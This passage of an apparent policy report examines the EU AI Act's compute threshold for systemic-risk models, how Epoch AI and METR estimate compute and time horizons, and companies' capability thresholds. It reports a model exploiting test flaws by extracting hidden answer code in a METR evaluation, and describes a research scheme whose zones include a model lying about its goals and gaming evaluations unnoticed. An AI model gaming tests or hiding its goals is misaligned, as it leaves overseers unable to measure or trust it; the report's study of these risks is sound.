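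To change the number, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Act says that the Commission "shall" do this when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed for a higher number to spare local companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

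The legislature also left the threshold unchanged when it amended the Act that summer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and has been in force since 27 July, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The regulation postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and shows no amendment to the classification rule or the notification procedure.

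### The duties and their enforcement

Companies with a systemic-risk model have four duties beyond the ordinary ones. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models;
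- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation requirements, unless the model is classified as a systemic risk.

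These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office relied on cooperation until it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the Commission can also order a company to take a model off the market.

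The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies that have systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has some time, though, because companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

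### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for a threshold of this kind. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as training compute increases. Models that predict better also tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures could also do more harm.

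The connection is loose, but training compute has practical advantages over other measures. A company can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it without learning the company's secrets. A company also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the model will then usually be less capable.

Training compute also tracks cost, so the threshold places the burden on developers who can afford it, and few university laboratories will cross it unintentionally. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and, according to the company's chief executive, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

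Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability tests are a better proxy for a model's danger than training compute, and that a good risk estimate would be better still. But a regulator can't test a model before it exists or count its users before it is released. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and capability tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a company must keep. They would allow some precautions to start at the compute threshold, as long as officials could lift them later if they proved unnecessary.

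The United States was the first to try such a threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department used that figure in its proposed survey. The order mainly required companies to report information. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and companies above it must also reduce the risks they find, so a badly placed threshold has greater consequences in Europe. California later adopted 10²⁶ for its frontier AI law.

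### How a fixed line ages

The European threshold reflects the technology of 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and few other models came close. The research group Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly announced models above the threshold and another 22 that it thinks are below it but cannot rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the count must now be higher.

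Most of the 33 figures are educated guesses, since many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of them as high-precision. It estimated some of the others from scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the method put it above the threshold at 1.5 × 10²⁵. The AI Office, unlike outsiders, can demand the company's own figure.

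In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many models would exceed various training-compute thresholds. It projected the world's total AI compute, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions found for 2017 to 2023. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection for the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

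| Forecast | Line | By | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

In their GovAI forecast, Kumar and Manning give 90 percent intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.

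The number of models above the threshold grows at an increasing rate because frontier training compute keeps rising while the threshold stays fixed. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, so the threshold falls another factor of ten behind the frontier every 17 to 20 months. In their model, each class of models is about a tenth the size of the class above and gets roughly a tenth as much total compute, so the two classes contain about the same number of models. Each time the threshold falls behind by another factor of ten, the number of new models above it each year therefore rises by roughly 15.

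Both forecasts only approximate the number of models that will be subject to the Act. They could be too low because they rely on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. They could be too high because some large models will never be sold in Europe, and it is unclear whether image and video generators are legally general-purpose. Growth in pre-training may also have slowed, as Toby Ord of Oxford argued in 2025. But even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range is three times Epoch AI's count of 33. At that level, a label that lawmakers meant for a handful of exceptional models would apply to more than a hundred.

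### A line that moves with the frontier

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the record. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, and somewhere between 6 and 35 allowing for uncertainty. Erben and colleagues want much the same result, and recommend that the EU use its threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. (Heim is an author of that study too, so the two are not entirely independent defences of compute thresholds.)

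The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so such a rule would set the threshold at about 4.6 × 10²⁵. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, six would qualify, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-4 and GPT-4o would no longer qualify, although OpenAI released GPT-4o only nine months before Grok-3 appeared.

A relative threshold suits the Act's wording, which defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models at the time. It would also adjust as training runs grow, whereas the Commission would have to predict that growth to pick a new fixed number that will still make sense in 2028.

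A model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous when a competitor trains a bigger one. If the threshold is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, it should arguably fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler discuss reasons to move it in either direction. Raising it could be justified if experience showed that models just above it pose little risk, or if society got better at coping with attacks. The best threshold depends on whether the Commission wants to monitor the few most advanced models or all models above some level of danger, and it can't do both for long with the Act's single threshold.

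A ratio would also have practical drawbacks. A company's duties would depend on the size of its competitors' training runs, which they may keep secret, and one enormous run could release a dozen other models from supervision at once. The Commission could reduce these problems by recalculating the threshold once a year and publishing the result. Erben and colleagues suggest a less mechanical approach, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

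### Capability without a larger training run

Changing the threshold would not help with capability that comes from sources other than training compute. The most discussed of these is compute used at inference. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, often do better when they take more steps before answering.

Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using ten times more inference compute improves performance roughly as much as using five times more pre-training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations runs with 10,000 times its normal inference compute. That is four tenfold increases, equivalent to increasing pre-training compute fivefold four times, so the model performs as if it had been trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The Act would still count only the original 10²⁴, which is a tenth of its threshold.

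The exchange rate doesn't hold for every task or method. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and Ord doubted that anybody could make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount on a model of GPT-4's generation. But developers were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much inference as its smallest reasoning model used.

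The cost of inference offers some protection. A company pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs, but it pays for inference with every answer. If a model needs 100 times the usual inference to do something dangerous, the same chips can support only a hundredth as many copies doing it. That is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once, though it may not matter to an attacker who needs only one good answer.

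Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, collect more recent examples. In one, a new inference method let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. By the rule of thumb, training a model that small would take over 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, more than 20 times as many as for the 100-billion-parameter model above.

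Goemans and colleagues also consider tools and scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it search files, run programs or divide work among several copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Scaffolds cost little compared with pre-training, and their designs spread freely once published. Restricted assets such as classified data could add abilities that no developer can test. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

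Google DeepMind must comply with the rules whose limits these authors describe, and focusing on tools and customers would shift some of the burden away from developers. The authors' examples are public, though, and Ansari, an academic at the University of Chester, reaches a similar view, finding that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice all leave out inference.

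Distillation is a less clear-cut gap. The Act's count includes synthetic data generation, so it should include the compute used to produce the training examples. The Commission's guidelines also treat smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But a developer who distills another company's model will often not know how much compute went into that model, and an outsider can't determine this from the smaller model.

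The guidelines also make whoever modifies a model responsible for the modified version once the modification uses one third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission chose a high figure so that ordinary fine-tuning would not turn thousands of small companies into regulated providers. However, this rule again uses compute as a proxy for capability, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

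Better algorithms gradually weaken the threshold for all developers. As developers learn to get more from each operation, models trained just below the fixed threshold become more capable each year.

The Act's threshold leaves out inference after a model's release, but it covers some of the inference used in training. Developers increasingly let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. Ord compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played thousands of games of Go against itself. In each round the program searched many moves ahead, which made it stronger but slower. It then learned to predict the results of that search without running it, and the improved program began the next round. Ord thinks the same loop might produce explosive growth in the abilities of general models. Under Recital 111, much of the compute used in that loop would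 count as synthetic data generation, so the total would rise along with the model's abilities.

### The case for keeping the line

Ansari concludes that training compute does not, empirically, determine capability at the frontier. Heim and Koessler never said that it did, and compute can serve as a filter without determining capability. An airport metal detector reacts to belt buckles and misses plastic explosives, but guards use it only to decide whom to search. A compute threshold is useful in the same way only if most models that need closer examination are above it and most models below it can safely be left alone. Even critics mostly accept compute as a filter. Ansari would keep thresholds as a preliminary screen, and Goemans and colleagues want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them.

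Omitting inference from the threshold also matters less for models already above it. Their developers must assess risks from a model's use as well as its development, so they have to consider what customers could do with more inference and better tools, though they can't foresee everything. Developers of models below the threshold have no such duty unless the Commission designates their models, so the omission leaves a gap there.

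How well the filter works therefore depends on how the Commission handles misclassified models. The maker of a harmless model above the threshold has good reason to file a rebuttal, but somebody else has to notice a dangerous model below it, because its maker has good reason to keep quiet. The scientific panel can raise an alert, and since August 2026 whistleblowers and companies that build on a model have had their own channels to the AI Office. Any of them may miss a model that becomes dangerous only with a scaffold that nobody has yet published.

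Staffing will limit both kinds of correction. If 33 models were above the threshold, the evaluation unit would have roughly one person per model. If there were 165, Kumar and Manning's median, and no new staff, each person would have four or five, plus any work on models below it. Raising the threshold would free staff to look for smaller models that matter, but it would also make designation more important, because more models would fall below the threshold. Yet LexisNexis reported that the priorities for 2026 include reviewing the threshold, while work on the criteria for systemic risk has been moved down the list.

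## Public records of model releases and capabilities

Outsiders, unlike the European Commission, have to work out a model's training compute from whatever the company publishes. Two American nonprofits do much of the outside monitoring, though neither can compel a company to disclose anything. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps a database of more than 3,000 AI systems, with figures for the compute, data and hardware used to train them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how long and difficult a task a model can complete by itself.

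### How Epoch AI finds a model

To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs. It then searched public leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. It looked more closely at any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

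Leaderboards are little help with video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI instead compared the quality of their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 made better videos and came from companies with plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judged that both probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

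If a developer publishes its training compute, the researchers record it. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, they prefer to estimate it with a rule of thumb from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. This requires few assumptions, but it only works if the developer has disclosed both numbers.

The second method starts from the hardware and depends on utilisation, the fraction of their rated speed that the chips actually reach. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version of ImageGPT, a picture-generating model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100 is rated at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format OpenAI probably used, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilisation at 30 percent, the estimate is:

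2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent utilisation, so a wrong guess about it adds limited error to an estimate of training compute. Other missing details matter more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, reports a week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

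The third method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers take models with known compute and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They use the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score, then take the median across benchmarks. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but some are much worse. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. It also fails for reasoning models, because extra compute at inference raises their scores, so Epoch AI gave no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects capability, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

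Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry, which stands for a 90 percent interval:

| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figure or all the details needed |
| Likely | 10 | Some details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are largely guesswork |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, and a factor of 31 in either direction gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. That range runs from far below the European threshold to well above the American one, so someone with only public information could not be sure whether GPT-4 exceeded either threshold.

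The long-run trend is more certain than most of the individual entries, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. But the record is becoming sparse for the largest runs. Epoch AI's overview, which includes data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a larger run should have followed long ago. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly or companies now publish too little for outsiders to estimate them.

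### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures capability more directly, by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

First, METR times paid contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

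Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six to eight times on every task. A program marks each run as pass or fail, and people review suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, the equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The fit finds the two unknowns: h, which is the 50 percent time horizon, and β, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

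| Human time | Successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 | about 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of four whenever the tasks get four times longer. The points therefore lie on a straight line when the logarithm of the odds is plotted against the logarithm of task length, and β is 1. The 50 percent time horizon is four hours and the 80 percent horizon is one hour. In general, the 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon, h, divided by 4 to the power 1/β. If β were 0.6, a model with the same four-hour horizon would have an 80 percent horizon of only 24 minutes.

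The four hours measure how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can be much higher or lower on any one of them. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

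Real results fit the curve less neatly. In March, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. The 80 percent horizon, however, almost doubled to more than two hours.

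### The latest readings

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
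| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

In November METR published new results from a revised set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

The trend has also steepened. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. By October 2026, its fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158), or sevenfold growth a year. The November estimate is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

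### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

For much of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In January, it had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026).

Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of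 these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on scores OpenAI had shared and partly on an extrapolation of the long-term trend.

The November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) added much longer tasks, so METR can measure the strongest models again. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR had found in March that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for one person's timed attempt. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to be ones whose length was overestimated. Correcting for that might cut the best models' 50 percent horizons by around 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

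Errors in measured time horizons matter more for some uses than for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is equivalent to about four months of progress. Officials planning for the next few years can tolerate an error of that size, but a company whose legal duties started at a horizon of 40 hours could reasonably object, since the true horizon behind a measurement of 40 hours might be as low as 17 or as high as 92.

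Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted the data for 26 models and found a different problem. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They dispute that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

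### Many benchmarks on one scale

Measuring a time horizon requires data on how long tasks take people, which most benchmarks lack. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* doesn't need this data and combines many benchmarks into one score. Like the time horizon, it draws on item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time.

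The index can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, model A scores 73 percent on an easy benchmark, and model B scores 73 percent on a hard one. Model C takes both, scoring 88 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. In the simplest version of the method, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. This logarithm is about 1 for a score of 73 percent, 2 for 88 percent and 0 for 50 percent. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, C's ability is 2, so the hard benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. A's ability is then 1 and B's is 3. The real index fits many such scores together, and in November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version with better estimates of uncertainty.

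The main advantage of an index is continuity, because it can add harder tests as old ones become too easy, as long as some models take both. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means the best models score so close to full marks that the test can't distinguish between them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of a set of 37 benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four.

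Near the top of a test, small flaws also have large effects. Moving from 50 to 51 percent raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.04, while moving from 98 to 99 percent raises it by 0.7. A few badly written questions could therefore make one strong model look much better than another if the index gave that test much weight. Flawed questions also prevent anyone from measuring a 99 percent time horizon. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98 percent success rate, every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

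The index's units have no everyday meaning, so nobody can say what a five-point rise allows a model to do. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units in the way that degrees Celsius do, which makes it hard to justify calling one release a bigger leap than another. The mix of tests also affects how fast the index rises. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. An index made up mostly of such tests would rise faster than ability at other work.

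### Reliability and real work

A high average score can hide a lot of unreliability. Suppose two models each answer 97 percent of a test's questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3 percent, so it would still score 97 percent if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The second has a 3 percent chance of a mistake on each attempt at any question, so its score would fall to about 86 percent (0.97⁵). An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish the two. The second model's mistakes may not matter much to an attacker who can try again after each failure, but they would matter to a hospital that relied on the model.

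Good test scores also carry over poorly to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index.

METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at evaluation design, where Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" after every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are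 improving at them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the gap between time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and those on real work, using internal data published by OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times higher.

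The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the higher figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, not by testing the same models directly. The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's contractors come to each task with little context, so a repair that takes them half a day might take an engineer who knows the code 20 minutes. But context is unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge all of an agent's work instead of having a program score it. Its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, which much real work lacks.

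A regulator worried about misuse could still take the higher readings seriously, because breaking into a computer has a clear criterion for success and doesn't require well-organised code. They are a weaker guide to how soon AI could run a research project, where somebody has to decide what is worth trying.

### Models the public never sees

Public records mostly cover models that companies have released, but a company may use a stronger one internally for months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR rare access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

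According to Metavert, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent. It judged that the best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50 percent success and three to four hours for 80 percent. The 80 percent figures are the better basis for comparison because the 50 percent ones had already reached the limit of the task set. A horizon that doubles every 129 days takes four to six months to grow from 1.5 hours to three or four, so the public record was about that far behind.

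No law required the four companies to take part. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR did in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access to models and depends on companies' goodwill to test them before release. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its findings, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

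A company can also grant access and then limit what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

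Even released models can go unmeasured. METR has limited staff, and a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. By the summer of 2026, its public chart still had no readings for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### What government bodies add

Governments can pay for testing that doesn't depend on donors or on one small team. Sarma and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both public bodies, already do some of this testing, and they want governments to fund much more. They recommend secret test questions that developers cannot train on, and benchmarks with new questions every month.

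In June 2026 the British institute ran frontier models on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, and found that they did better with a larger inference budget, meaning more tokens and more attempts, according to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a critical blog post about METR. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless each comes with the budget used, and a test on a small budget may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

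The International AI Safety Report gives governments that disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, though it runs no tests. It comes out about once a year, but the time horizon now grows about tenfold in that time. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They would instead track several imperfect indicators continuously.

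They also suggest a trigger that depends on this kind of record: once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, officials should reconsider any plans that assume powerful AI is a long way off. METR's November measurement was about one work week. If that is a 50 percent horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, one more doubling would bring it to two weeks in less than four months. The 80 percent horizon has usually been four to ten times shorter, so on the same trend it would take another seven to 12 months to reach two weeks. A government that adopted the trigger would have to specify a success rate, and its choice could move the date by up to a year.

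## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards inside companies

A high reading on METR's chart doesn't oblige anyone to act, but the companies that build the models have accepted some limited obligations. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, they promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one.

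If a company sets its threshold at a dangerous capability, it learns that it needs safeguards only once it has a dangerous model. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose looking instead for the steps that lead up to the capability.

### Steps towards a dangerous ability

Pistillo and Stix, of the research group Apollo Research, call a lesser ability a "precursory capability" if a dangerous ability is impossible without it. For example, a thief who wants to empty a bank vault has to open the lock, which requires skill with tools, and that skill requires good hand-eye coordination. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to work out how an accident could unfold.

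The companies that signed the Seoul commitments would identify the precursors together and sort them into zones by how close they are to an agreed red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The paper's example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The earliest precursors include a model's ability to reason about itself and about the existence of oversight. Later, the model can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. It can then lie about its goals, and later do so under strong oversight. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

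No ordinary test could place a model in that last zone, because a model that belonged there would pass it. Any warning of scheming must therefore come from the earlier zones.

Pistillo and Stix propose that a company tell a government AI institute, such as the British or American one, as soon as its internal tests find a precursor. Companies have usually disclosed such findings at release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, 12 weeks later. Pistillo and Stix would send the findings to institutes rather than the public because some could be dangerous if misused, and because they think a neutral recipient that keeps secrets is less likely to set off a race between companies. The institutes would guard the findings more closely the nearer they came to a red line, classifying them if necessary, and would exchange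 them with trusted counterparts abroad. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts such information into what the institutes should share by default, what they should judge case by case, and what requires a strong relationship of trust.

The scheme depends on each step being necessary, but a model might reach a dangerous ability by a route that nobody had mapped. It might also pass through several zones between rounds of tests. Notices about the earliest zones would be of little use to an institute, because so many models can now reason about oversight. Pistillo and Stix offer the scheming example only as an illustration and set no pass marks, so somebody would still have to decide what score on what test counts as having an ability.

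### What the companies promise

The companies' frameworks mostly define levels of danger, without tracing a chain of necessary steps. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. The framework also has research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

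Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company replaced that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

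| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What any developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
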